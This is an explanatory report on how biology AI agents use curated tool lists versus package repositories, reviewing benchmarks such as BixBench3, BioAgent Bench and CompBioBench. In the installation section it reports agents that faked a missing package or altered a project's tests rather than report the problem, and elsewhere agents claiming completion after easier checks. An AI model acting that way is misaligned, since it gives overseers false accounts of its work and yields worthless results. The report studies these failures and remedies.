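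One database often accounts for several tools. Gao and colleagues demonstrated ToolUniverse by looking for a better cholesterol drug, and they name 13 tools that search six sources. DrugBank, Open Targets and the Human Protein Atlas have three tools each, PubChem has two, and ChEMBL and Europe PMC have one each. Two of the DrugBank tools return the names and descriptions of drugs, but one searches by the protein that a drug acts on and the other by the disease it treats. Biomni has one function per online database, so these 13 tools would count as six under its method.

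ToolUniverse also counts combinations of its other tools as tools. For example, one combined tool searches three collections of scientific papers and has a language model summarize the results. An agent could get the same result by using the four parts one after another. Another item on the list is a tool for asking a human expert for advice.

ToolUniverse is also easier to expand than Biomni. A developer can add a tool with a short description and a function, or connect an outside server and register all of its tools at once. ToolUniverse can also generate new tools from a description in plain language. Gao and colleagues give each tool test cases and have experts review examples of its inputs and outputs. The number of tools rose nearly fivefold in about a year, but the range of things they can do probably grew by less.

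### Claude Science lists skills and connectors

Anthropic advertises "over 60 curated skills and connectors" for Claude Science, covering fields such as genomics, proteomics and structural biology. It separately mentions more than 60 scientific databases. The two counts probably overlap, because a connector can link to a database.

A skill is a set of instructions for a kind of work. Biomni Lab has skills too, and Phylo's *Skills & Capabilities* says they can include reference material, scripts and examples of the expected output. A skill can involve a dozen packages or none. One for single-cell data, for example, might tell the agent which packages to install, what order to use them in, and which mistakes to look for.

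Users can also write their own skills. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, made about 20 for Claude Science, a third of the advertised number, just to write long literature reviews. The number of skills is a poor measure of how much software Claude can use, particularly since it can install packages from all four repositories.

### What one item means on each list

| List | Items | What one item is |
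|---|---|---|
| Biomni's tools | 150 | A tested function for a specialized job, which may run an AI model or provide a laboratory protocol |
| Biomni's packages | 105 | A software package with any number of functions |
| Biomni's databases | 59 | A whole database, either online or downloaded |
| ToolUniverse's tools | Over 1,000 | One operation with set inputs, such as one kind of database search |
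| Claude Science's skills and connectors | Over 60 | Instructions for a kind of work, or a link to an outside tool or data source |
| Bioconda's packages | 12,321 | A software package with any number of functions |

These differences make ratios between the counts a very misleading measure of each agent's scope. The central estimate of about 12,000 biology packages is 12 times ToolUniverse's 1,000 tools, 80 times Biomni's 150, and 200 times Claude Science's 60 skills and connectors. ToolUniverse's count is about 17 times Claude Science's, but most of that gap arises because ToolUniverse's count includes single database searches, while Claude Science's includes whole workflows.

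### Comparing packages with packages

Biomni's count of 105 packages is the most comparable to the repository counts. It can be compared with the count for one repository or with the estimates of distinct biology packages across all four repositories.

| Repository count | Packages | Ratio to Biomni's 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Bioconductor's software packages | 2,521 | 24 |
| All of Bioconda | 12,321 | 117 |
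| Distinct biology packages, low estimate | 8,580 | 82 |
| Distinct biology packages, central estimate | 12,050 | 115 |
| Distinct biology packages, high estimate | 21,780 | 207 |

The figures for Bioconda and the central estimate are close only by coincidence, since they cover different sets of packages.

The evidence is only precise enough to put the ratio at roughly 100. That may be slightly too low, because Biomni's 105 packages include some that aren't strictly biological, such as the general image-analysis library scikit-image. If a fifth of the 105 were general packages, the central ratio would rise from 115 to about 143.

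Using the raw total of 969,000 packages would give a ratio of more than 9,000, but that mostly reflects the size of PyPI.

The ratio compares the software that Biomni has installed with the 12,000 packages that an agent could install, not with packages that a rival agent has ready to use. Biomni may be able to install just as many. Huang and colleagues report that the open-source version runs the model's code with full system privileges and network access. Unless the user restricts it, the agent should therefore be able to install packages from Bioconda too.

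The agents in BixBench3 had access to the same repositories but had to install most of their biology software themselves. Biomni's developers saved their agent some of the work of finding and installing common packages, but didn't necessarily give it access to more packages.

### Comparing functions with functions

Biomni's 150 tools are closer in kind to the functions inside a package than to packages. Some packages have a great many:

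| Package | What it does | Separate commands or tools |
|---|---|---|
| samtools | Sorts, filters and summarizes aligned sequencing reads | About 40 |
| bedtools | Compares regions of a genome | About 40 |
| EMBOSS | Analyzes DNA and protein sequences | More than 200 |
| ToolUniverse | Provides scientific tools for agents | More than 1,000 |

An agent can install each of the four packages with one command, the first three from Bioconda and ToolUniverse from PyPI. EMBOSS alone has more programs than Biomni has tools. ToolUniverse has nearly seven times as many tools as Biomni, but it counts as only one of the 928,990 packages on PyPI.

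Even these figures depend on what counts as one function. ToolUniverse has separate tools for searching DrugBank by protein and by disease. The samtools command `view` can convert a file to another format, extract the reads from one part of a genome, discard poorly aligned reads, or take a random sample, so dividing it the same way would give at least four tools.

However, many package functions are simple. In EMBOSS, `revseq` reverses a DNA sequence and swaps each base for its partner, and `transeq` translates DNA into protein. An agent could write either in a few lines, so neither would have met Biomni's requirement for difficulty. A single Biomni tool can also do the work of several package functions. The table therefore doesn't show that EMBOSS can do more than Biomni.

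Nobody seems to have counted the functions in the 12,000 or so biology packages. If they averaged three each, the total would be about 36,000, or 240 times the number of Biomni's tools. If they averaged ten, it would be about 800 times. Three may be closer for a typical package, since many implement a single method with one main function, although large suites like EMBOSS raise the average. Either way, the gap between the lists and the repositories is probably wider for functions than for packages.

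An agent that runs code can use these functions once it has installed the package, but an agent limited to function calling needs a developer to write a wrapper for each one.

### Many listed packages come from the repositories

Most packages on curated lists are also in the repositories. The overview diagram in the paper by Huang and colleagues names 14 of Biomni's packages, and all 14 are in at least one of the four repositories. For example, PyPI has Scanpy (for single-cell data), Biopython and scikit-image; Bioconductor has DESeq2; and Bioconda has bwa, PLINK and the sequence aligner MUSCLE. The diagram shows well-known packages, which are the most likely to be in a repository, so the share among all 105 of Biomni's packages could be lower.

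A collection of biology skills for agents has the same pattern. Its installation instructions, which appear in agskills.dev's *bio spatial transcriptomics spatial data io*, name 31 packages:

| Repository | Packages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bioconda | 18 | STAR, samtools, fastp |
| PyPI | 8 | Biopython, pysam |
| Bioconductor | 4 | DESeq2, clusterProfiler |
| CRAN | 1 | Seurat |

No package on that list comes from anywhere else. Some are in more than one repository, so the table lists each package under the repository indicated by its installation command, except Seurat, which is under CRAN because BiocManager gets it from there.

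If this is typical, an agent with access to the repositories can already get nearly all the packages on a curated list. The developers contribute by choosing the packages and getting them to run together, which can help a lot. A researcher who wants to analyze single-cell data doesn't benefit much from thousands of unfamiliar names, and would probably be happy with the few packages that most other people use.

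### What curated lists have that repositories lack

Curated lists have an advantage in databases. Biomni has 59, while a package repository normally has only software for searching databases that others run. Bioconductor's annotation packages are a partial exception because they contain copies of reference data, but those copies can fall behind the online databases.

An agent without Biomni's functions could still search ClinVar by writing its own query, if its network settings allow it to contact the site. It would need to know or look up how ClinVar organizes its data, which Biomni's function handles automatically. The function is therefore mostly a convenience for an agent with open internet access, but an agent that can reach only the repositories would not have the data without it.

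Hosted AI models are also outside the repositories. Claude Science can use Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, and OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures, through the same NVIDIA toolkit as Boltz-2. ToolUniverse also includes Boltz-2. An agent that uses a hosted version sends its protein and small molecule to a server that already has the weights and a GPU, so it doesn't need to find either.

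Curated platforms can also include advice on how to do experiments and analyses. Biomni now has a Know-How Library of laboratory protocols, guides to good analysis, and solutions to common problems. The agent automatically receives the documents that seem relevant to its task. Each document lists its license, and Biomni's commercial mode leaves out those not licensed for commercial use. The repositories have package manuals and Bioconductor's 29 workflows, but these mainly explain how to use software and are unlikely to help with laboratory problems such as cells that keep dying.

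In one case study, Biomni used its tools and laboratory knowledge to help a scientist insert a guide RNA, which directs a gene-editing enzyme to its target, into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Huang and colleagues report that Biomni marked the plasmid's important features, designed the guide RNA and the DNA the scientist needed to order, wrote laboratory instructions, and simulated the finished plasmid. The scientist followed the instructions exactly and tested two of the resulting bacterial colonies, and both had the intended sequence. An agent could find packages for the design and simulation in the repositories, but it would need to get the laboratory instructions elsewhere or rely on its model's training to write them.

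A platform can also give an agent access to private resources, which public repositories can't supply. A laboratory can connect its own software or instruments to ToolUniverse without publishing them, and Claude Science has connectors for the same purpose.

An agent can use both a curated list and the repositories. Biomni and ToolUniverse are both on PyPI, so an agent that starts with only a shell could install either, though ToolUniverse should be easier to set up. Many of ToolUniverse's tools send requests to outside servers, so whether they work would depend on the agent's network settings. On the BixBench3 machine, for example, an agent could install ToolUniverse without approval but would need approval to contact ChEMBL.

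## How much of the reachable set agents find, install and use

An agent with access to the four repositories can install roughly 12,000 biology packages, but it will never consider most of them, and some of those it tries won't work. To use a package for a task, the agent has to recall or look up its name, install it, run it on the data and read the output correctly. Researchers have measured parts of this process, mostly outside biology. No study seems to have followed a large sample of biology packages through all four steps.

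### The four steps as a formula

The chance that an agent gets through all four steps is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{use}) = P(F) \times P(I \mid F) \times P(R \mid F, I) \times P(C \mid F, I, R)$$

F means the agent finds the package's name, I means it installs the package, R means it runs the package on the data, and C means it reads the output correctly. P(I | F) is the chance that the agent installs the package given that it has found the name.

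Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 agents get a task that calls for a particular package. 80% of them find its name (800 agents), 90% of those install it (720), 75% of those get it to run on the data (540), and 80% of those read the output correctly (432). Fewer than half of the agents succeed, even though at least 75% of those that reach each step complete it.

An agent's average chance of using a biology package depends heavily on whether the average is taken over packages or over tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has an 80% chance of using each of 1,000 well-known packages and a 10% chance of using each of 11,000 obscure ones. Averaged over packages, its chance is about 16%. If nine out of ten tasks call for a well-known package, its chance averaged over tasks is 73%.

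Multiplying success rates from separate studies can also give the wrong overall rate, because the same packages tend to be easy at every step. A famous package has more tutorials for the model to learn from and more users who have reported installation problems. If half of all packages succeed every time at each of four steps and the other half succeed 50% of the time, the average for each step is 75%, and multiplying the four averages gives 32%. The true overall rate is 53%, because the easy half always succeeds. The rates in the rest of this section therefore can't simply be put into the formula, since they come from different packages, models and tasks.

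### Finding: invented names

An agent can recall a package's name from its training or look it up, for example in a repository's index or with a web search. An agent that relies on recall sometimes gives the name of a package that doesn't exist.

In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each, half about Python and half about JavaScript. Churilov checked the package names in the answers against PyPI and npm, the main JavaScript repository. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. The rate was higher for Python (4.4% to 6.0%) than for JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%).

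A 2024 study with the same questions found that commercial models invented 5.2% of package names on average and open models 21.7%. The only open model in the 2026 test, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, so the gap has closed, at least for large models. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of its Python package names, and one with 6.7 billion invented 12.6%. This could matter to a laboratory that runs a small model on its own computers to keep patient data private.

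Churilov's rates may be too high for today's best agents, because GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting and neither of the two Claude models used extended thinking. But they may be too low for biology packages, since the questions were about general programming and models may know less about the names of biology packages. Nobody has published a comparable test for Bioconda, Bioconductor or CRAN.

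Some package names that models appear to invent are real import names. In Python, the name in an `import` line can differ from the name that pip needs. Biopython, for example, loads with `import Bio`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted 26 names as inventions of all five models when the models had written correct `import` lines. An agent that copies an import name into an install command may get an error or a different package.

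An invented package name usually does little harm, because the install fails and the agent tries something else. The risk is that someone has since published a package under that name. About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. All five models invented the same 104 names, including 88 for PyPI, so attackers can predict which names to register.

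### Finding: the pull of popular packages

Overlooking a suitable package is probably a bigger problem than inventing one, because the agent gets no error message when it overlooks a package. Models are most likely to overlook packages that few people write about.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without saying which library to use. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. Python has hundreds of thousands of packages, but the reference solutions used only 34 libraries, so the small number mostly reflects the tasks.

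The results for NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, are better evidence of a bias. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The prompt told the models to use an outside library, which may have encouraged this, although Twist and colleagues found similar preferences with other wordings. The models tested, which include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

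Agents working in real projects use a much wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed on GitHub. The agents imported 3,988 external libraries, 948 of them in Python, but only 1.3% of the changes (2.8% for Python) added a new dependency. Most of the variety therefore came from libraries the projects already used, so it isn't good evidence that agents look for unfamiliar packages.

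A software project is also a poor model for data analysis. Developers have good reasons to avoid new dependencies, since somebody has to maintain them for years, but an agent that analyzes one dataset on a temporary machine doesn't have to maintain the packages it installs.

Agents may also write their own code instead of looking for a package. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in software projects and recorded what it picked. Custom code was among the picks in 12 of the 20 tool categories and was the most common single choice overall. Custom code is fine for a short calculation but would be riskier for a method like DESeq2, where a homemade version could easily leave out corrections that DESeq2's developers have added over the years.

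In biology, a preference for popular packages often leads to the right choice. An agent comparing gene activity between two groups will probably choose DESeq2, as most biologists would. The preference does more harm when the best package is new or specialized. For example, a model whose training ended before Bioconductor added betterChromVAR in April 2026 will probably use the older, slower chromVAR unless it searches.

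None of these experiments tested how well an agent searches for biology software. A direct test would give agents biological questions and access to the repositories' indexes, without naming any programs, and have biologists judge the software they choose. It should include questions for which no well-known package exists.

### Installing: success depends on the test

In *Deploy-Master*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a pair of language models to try to build 52,550 scientific tools from their public source code, and 50,112 of the builds (95%) succeeded. One model writes the build instructions, and the other checks them against the tool's files and suggests corrections. In early trials with a single model, 50% to 60% of builds worked. Builds succeeded less often for tools written in C, C++ and R, which are common in biology software.

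A tool passed if it could run one minimal command. That shows that the program starts, but a program that prints its help page can still crash on real data.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test. For each of 51 published papers with code, an agent had to set up a blank machine so that a chosen experiment would run. The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 51% of the tasks, and the worst completed 8%. Many of the tasks were unusually difficult. For example, 22 needed a GPU and five needed a custom Linux kernel. Only seven were in scientific computing, and no model completed more than four of those.

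Both experiments started from source code, whereas conda downloads Bioconda packages that are already compiled and tested. An agent should therefore succeed with well over half of Bioconda's packages. The 95% figure may even be too low for these packages if the test is only whether the program starts.

An agent can also hide a failed installation. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small software projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, such as one on a company's private server. Instead of reporting the problem, one setup agent faked the package or changed the project's tests in all 16 runs without a rule against this, and in 15 of 24 runs with such a rule. An analysis that relies on a fake package could look complete even though its results are worthless.

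Matter's most effective remedy was a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. In a simple agent with both, neither of the two models Matter tested cheated in any of 16 runs. The remedy was harder to add to existing agents. In one, it worked only after Matter also replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing tests.

### Running: the BixBench3 results

BixBench3 is the best available test of whether agents can run biology software on real data. Koch and colleagues published it in August 2026. Its 20 tasks call for 138 output files, such as tables of gene activity. The studies behind the tasks cover 17 laboratory methods, and each task has between 7 and 241 GB of raw data. Thirteen models each attempted every task once.

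A program compares each output with the published version. For a table of gene activity, it multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{score} = F_1(\text{rows}) \times F_1(\text{columns}) \times \text{CCC}$$

The first two measure whether the agent's table has the right genes and samples. F₁ is twice the number of matching entries divided by the total number of entries in both tables. The last is Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the values are identical and falls if they differ in pattern or scale.

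Suppose the published table has 10,000 genes, the agent's has 9,000, and 8,550 are in both. The F₁ for rows is 2 × 8,550 ÷ 19,000 = 0.90. If the samples all match and the concordance is 0.92, the score is 0.90 × 1 × 0.92 = 0.83. An output passes at 0.80 or above, so this one would pass.

To set the pass mark, Koch and colleagues had biologists rate 25 outputs by how well they preserved the meaning of the originals. They set it at 0.80, the average score of the outputs that the biologists considered at least mostly accurate. Some of those outputs probably scored below the average, so the benchmark may fail some good work. All 25 outputs came from a single model, GLM 5.2.

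A model's score is the share of its outputs that pass each task, averaged over the 20 tasks. GPT 5.6 Sol had the highest score, 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47 and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.46. With only 20 tasks, differences this small don't show which of the four is best. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, mainly because it got the format wrong in three tasks. Without those tasks, it would have been almost level with GPT 5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored zero.

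The averages over all 13 models show where agents had the most trouble:

| Tasks or outputs | Average score or share that passed |
|---|---|
| Tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data | 0.37 |
| Tasks with 50 to 100 GB | 0.34 |
| Tasks with more than 100 GB | 0.10 |
| Outputs one analysis step from the raw data | 0.30 |
| Outputs two steps away | 0.44 |
| Outputs three or more steps away | 0.24 |

Large datasets were by far the hardest. Long analyses were also difficult, probably because an early mistake affects every later step, although outputs two steps from the raw data did better than those one step away. Because an output can depend on several programs, an agent can score 0.48 even if it fails with far fewer than half of the packages it tries. With four programs in a row and nothing else that could go wrong, 48% of outputs would pass if each program worked about 83% of the time.

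An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The most expensive models weren't the best. Koch and colleagues used GPT 5.5 to label the failures. Repeatedly retrying a failed command was 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of attempts as in all attempts, and stopping too early was twice as common.

Setup failures were also more common among the lowest-scoring attempts. Failed setup could lower a score, but weaker models may also be worse at both setup and analysis. GPT 5.5 had access to the grades when it assigned the labels, so it may have been more likely to flag problems in low-scoring attempts.

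Wrong settings, by contrast, were less common among the lowest-scoring attempts. Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent has to get fairly far before it can make this mistake. The formula uses conditional probabilities because an agent can't choose the wrong settings for a program it hasn't installed.

BixBench3 doesn't test whether agents can find suitable tools, because its prompts name the methods to use. Koch and colleagues had to name them to grade the outputs automatically, since an agent that chose a different but equally valid program could get different numbers and fail. An agent given only the biological question would probably do worse at reproducing the same results.

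### Reading the output

Mistakes in reading the output can be the hardest to notice because the agent gets no warning when it misreads a correct table. When an installation fails, the agent sees an error message and can try another package.

DESeq2's results are easy to misread in this way. For each gene, DESeq2 reports the change in activity on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means that activity doubled and −1 means that it halved. The sign depends on which group is the baseline. Unless the user specifies one, R uses the group whose name comes first in the alphabet. If the groups are called "mutant" and "wildtype", the mutants become the baseline, so a gene that is twice as active in the mutants gets a value of −1. Even if the software runs correctly, an agent that assumes the baseline is the normal animals, as it usually is, would report every change backward.

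BixBench3 catches some errors of this kind, because a table with reversed signs wouldn't match the published one. But it grades only files, so an agent could produce a correct table and then describe it wrongly without losing points.

Agents also misjudge whether their work is finished. In 102 of the 181 failed runs on DeployBench, the agent stopped by itself, often after checking something easier than the experiment in the paper. For instance, a library can load but still fail when used to train a model. A biologist who gives an agent an unfamiliar package should therefore ask for evidence beyond the agent's claim that it works, such as a run on data with a known answer.

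### How many tools Biomni uses for one task

An agent needs very few packages per task. Huang and colleagues recorded what Biomni did in eight kinds of research task, such as diagnosing rare diseases and identifying cell types. Depending on the kind of task, Biomni took an average of 6 to 24 steps and used an average of 0 to 4 of its specialized tools, 1 to 8 packages, and 0 to 3 items from its downloaded data.

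Even at the top of these ranges, Biomni used less than 3% of its 150 tools and less than 8% of its 105 packages. Eight packages would be less than 0.1% of the 12,000 in the repositories. The numbers are low partly because a language model selects the resources that seem relevant before Biomni makes its plan.

The tools an agent uses also depend on the task. Biomni mostly searched databases and papers when choosing genes for an experiment. When identifying cell types, it hardly used databases and wrote a lot of code with packages such as Scanpy.

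The number of packages in one task doesn't show how large a collection an agent needs. Ten tasks with eight packages each could involve the same eight every time or 80 different ones. Finding out would require a list of every package an agent used over hundreds of varied tasks, and Biomni's eight kinds of task are too few.

### A few packages get most of the downloads

Bioconductor's download scores give a broader picture. They count the distinct IP addresses that request a package in an average month, but they combine requests from people, agents and other automated systems.

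On December 5, 2026, the 75th package on Bioconductor's list had a score of 10,858, and most of the others scored far lower. In a convenience sample of the 165 packages whose names begin with A, seven scored above 10,000 and made up 47% of the sample's total score, while 115 (70%) scored below 1,000.

The low scores may exaggerate how many people use the less popular packages. DESeq, the predecessor of DESeq2, still scores 837, although few biologists have a reason to start a new analysis with it. Old scripts and programs that copy the whole repository could account for much of that score. Dependencies inflate many of the top scores. The highest-ranked package that a biologist would normally choose for an analysis is limma, a statistics package for gene activity, which ranks 17th with a score of 46,825.

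A package can be useful to an agent even if few people use it. One for a rare disease may have 300 users and be exactly right for one task. But low use suggests fewer tutorials, published examples and bug reports, so an agent is less likely to know the package and more likely to run into a problem that nobody has described.

### The jump in downloads in August 2026

Monthly downloads from Bioconductor's software repository roughly doubled from 8.8 million in July 2026 to 17.9 million in August, according to Bioconductor (2026). They were above 20 million in both September and October. One possible explanation is agents installing packages on fresh machines. PyPI's staff have named installs by agents as a reason for PyPI's rising costs.

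Downloads made a similar jump a year earlier, from 5.3 million in July 2025 to 18.0 million in August, and were back down to 8.1 million by October. The number of distinct addresses fell that August to about 170,000, an average of 106 downloads per address. A small number of machines seems to have made a very large number of downloads.

In August 2026, the number of addresses rose from about 823,000 to 3.0 million, with only six downloads per address. Large numbers of agents on temporary cloud machines could produce that pattern, but so could automated software tests or a program that copies the repository while switching between addresses. The figures don't record who or what made each request, so they don't show whether agents caused the increase.

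## Whether a wider choice of tools makes an agent more able

An agent uses only a few packages in a typical task, so access to 12,000 may not let it do much more than access to 105. In recent experiments, the best agents that installed their own software completed most of their biology tasks, and agents limited to a fixed list failed when the list had nothing suitable. But agents with the same tools got very different results, depending on the model and the harness.

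### The argument about advertised lists

The argument that tool lists are misleading has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent with permission to install packages can reach the software in the repositories.
2. Reachable software gives the agent abilities that it would otherwise lack.
3. Therefore, an advertised list understates what the agent can do.

The claim about reach is easy to check because it depends mostly on settings. Anthropic's *Tools and environments*, for example, lists Bioconda, PyPI, CRAN and Bioconductor among the default sources for Claude Science.

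The claim that more packages make an agent more able could mean two things. The weaker version is that some packages let an agent complete tasks it would otherwise fail. The stronger version is that ability grows in proportion to the number of packages, so an agent with access to 100 times as many packages as Biomni lists can do about 100 times as much.

A list of an agent's tools understates what the agent can do if it leaves out even one ability. In the worm task, for example, none of the agent's five tools aligns reads, but an agent that installs STAR can align them.

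The ambitious version of the claim is almost certainly false, since many packages do the same job. A wider choice could even make an agent worse if it picks an unsuitable package. However, a repository distracts an agent less than an equally long tool list. The harness typically sends the tool list to the model on every turn, whereas a repository's packages take up no space in the prompt until the agent looks for one.

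The best test of the claim about abilities would give one model the same tasks in the same harness, once with the repositories open and once with them closed. The gain from access would be:

$$\text{gain} = s_{\text{open}} - s_{\text{closed}}$$

Here, s is the share of tasks the agent completes. A third run, with a curated set of tools and no repositories, would show whether well-prepared software or a wide choice helps more. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for biology. Existing studies usually change several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much of a difference comes from the tools.

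### Biomni and a plain coding agent

Huang and colleagues compared Biomni with three simpler systems on the eight kinds of research task for which they recorded its tool use. The three were Claude 3.7 Sonnet without tools, a coding agent that could call functions and run code, and Biomni with a simpler planning method.

Biomni scored 43.0% higher than the coding agent on average. This is a relative gain, so if the coding agent scored 40% on a task, a 43% gain would bring Biomni to about 57%, not 83%.

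Biomni was ahead on all eight tasks, but two of them account for most of its average gain. The gains ranged from 3.6% to 180%, with a median of 19.4%. Without the largest, the average would fall to 23.5%.

Biomni's lead came partly from its planning, because it beat a version of itself with simpler planning by 20.4% on average. Comparing that simpler version with the coding agent should give a better idea of what the tools contributed. According to the gains that Huang and colleagues report for each task, the simpler version beat the coding agent on six tasks and lost on two, with a median lead of about 11%.

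Biomni had a much larger advantage on questions that require searching biological databases. It answered 74.4% correctly, compared with 40.8% for the coding agent and 74.7% for human experts. But Huang and colleagues had used 45 similar questions to improve Biomni's tools and database functions before testing it on 315 others. On 52 difficult biomedical questions for which they did no such preparation, Biomni scored 17.3% and the coding agent 12.8%, a difference of about two questions.

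The database result is good evidence for curation, but it is little evidence about the value of more packages, since package repositories mostly don't contain databases. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* describes the infrastructure for retrieving biological data as often "brittle, heterogeneous, and process-dependent". An agent without prepared functions can easily get an incomplete answer without noticing.

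Huang and colleagues don't say in the main text of their preprint whether the coding agent could install packages. If it couldn't, some of Biomni's lead may come simply from having biology software, which an agent with open repositories would also have. If it could, the lead is evidence that agents benefit when someone chooses and prepares the software for them.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint, and the model is now several generations old. The 2026 *Science* paper is titled *Autonomous biomedical research with an artificial intelligence agent*, according to Technology Networks' *AI co-scientist created to accelerate biomedical research*. The passages of the paper's abstract that Refractor quotes describe "strong generalization" across the same kinds of task but include no scores.

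Biomni also did better in a newer comparison, Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026). Biomni Lab answered 88.7% of 50 data-analysis questions correctly, while Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. On the full benchmark from which Phylo took the questions, they scored 52.2% and 39.5%. Biomni Lab's score was about a third higher in both cases.

Phylo sells Biomni Lab, selected the 50 questions and corrected some of them, so an independent test would be more convincing. Phylo doesn't name the model Biomni Lab used, and the lead could come from a better model or better instructions as well as from the tools.

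### Leskovec's case for ready-made tools

Jure Leskovec, the senior author of the Biomni paper, compared an agent to a carpenter in an interview with Stanford University, saying that "a carpenter without tools is just a carpenter who can talk".

Leskovec also contrasts Biomni with general agents like Claude Code. In *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, Leskovec asks why anyone would use AI to code research tools "when good tools already exist". Leskovec uses the term "automated suffering" for the work of getting AI-built apps to run and moving between programs.

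This is a good argument against having an agent write its own aligner, but a much weaker one against having it install STAR, which is also a good tool that already exists. An agent with access to Bioconda may start with no tools installed, but it can install any of a very large number for free. A prepared set of tools saves the agent from finding and installing them, and somebody has checked that they work together. An agent that needs an unusual tool is still better off with Bioconda.

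### Agents that install what they need

*BioAgent Bench* tests how well general coding agents do without a biology platform. Fa and colleagues ran models in Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode, three ordinary programs for software development. The agents had internet access and installed missing software themselves. The ten tasks included finding the genetic variant behind a case of cystic fibrosis and identifying viruses in samples from a dolphin.

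Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step of all ten analyses. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90% of the steps. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%, and the worst about 65%. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.)

A language model graded the work and was instructed to give more weight to evidence that the agent had finished the analysis than to the accuracy of its numbers. The scores therefore show that agents can find, install and run common biology software, but they are weaker evidence that the results were correct.

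Fa and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 repeat the tasks four times, except for one that needed too much computing power. They compared the lists of genes or other items in the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index averaged 0.43. For example, two runs that each list 100 genes and share 60 have an index of 60 ÷ 140 = 0.43. The numerical results agreed better, with an average correlation of 0.73, but this covers only the items that appeared in every run.

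Agreement between runs varied widely by task. The runs agreed perfectly on the cystic fibrosis variant and almost perfectly on a standard DESeq2 analysis, but their results had no items in common on a task about mutations in evolving bacteria. Some disagreement is reasonable when several methods are valid, but a biologist who ran such an agent only once could not tell how much the answer depended on chance.

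The agent was also easy to disrupt. It noticed deliberately corrupted data in seven of the ten tasks, but in some of those it carried on anyway. When Fa and colleagues padded the instructions with related but unnecessary text, it completed 28% fewer steps on average. In three tasks it made no progress, and kept restating the task before giving up. Access to more packages wouldn't have helped with either problem.

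CompBioBench grades the final answer instead of the steps. In *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology*, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks and a machine with minimal software. The agents had to get the tools and data themselves. To make sure each question had one correct answer, Nair and colleagues used artificial data or removed or scrambled the labels on real data.

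| Agent | All 100 tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with GPT 5.4 | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 49% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 69% |

All three agents are general-purpose, and each answered more than 80 of the 100 questions correctly. Their built-in tools alone would give little reason to expect such scores, which are the best evidence that an agent can do a wide range of biology without a curated list of tools. However, there was no run with the repositories closed, so the scores don't show how many of the tasks required new packages. The agents could have solved some tasks by writing their own code.

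Anthropic found something similar in *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), where Claude started with a small set of standard biology tools and could add others through pip and conda. To answer the 99 questions, Claude had to work out, for example, which gene was missing from a group of samples, or which sample came from the mother of another sample's donor. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the 76 questions that at least one human expert had solved, and 23.5% on the 23 that no one on a panel of up to five experts had solved.

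Each model had five attempts at every question. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more reliable on the easier group. Of the questions it solved at least once, it solved 86% of those in the easier group at least four times, compared with 44% of those in the harder group. A single success on a hard problem is therefore poor evidence that an agent can solve it regularly.

### Tools for fields that curated lists omit

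The repositories should help most when a task falls outside the fields a platform's makers had in mind. *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with code from GitHub. Its system, which turns a project's code into functions that an agent can call, produced 1,580 tools from 122 Python projects in 35 fields, including biology.

ToolRosella downloads a project, identifies its useful functions and installs its dependencies. It then writes a wrapper for each function and runs tests. If a test fails, a language model reads the error and revises the code, up to three times. Di and colleagues counted a project as successfully converted if it produced at least three working tools.

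| Method | Projects converted, out of 122 | Average time per project |
|---|---|---|
| A language model in one attempt | 10 (8.2%) | About 7 minutes |
| ToolRosella before repairs | 41 (33.6%) | About 7 minutes |
| ToolRosella after three rounds of repairs | 75 (61.5%) | Not stated separately |
| Human engineers with AI help | 110 (90.2%) | 32 minutes |

Installation was the main obstacle. Of the 81 projects that failed at first, 61 had problems with dependencies or the software environment. Agents should have less trouble with Bioconda's packages, which come already built and tested.

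Di and colleagues then gave agents tasks from all 35 fields. An agent with ToolRosella's tools completed 84.0% of them on average. Another language model judged the results, and humans reviewed unclear cases. Human engineers had finished the projects that ToolRosella couldn't convert, so the score shows what an agent can do with a good set of tools, rather than with only those ToolRosella built by itself.

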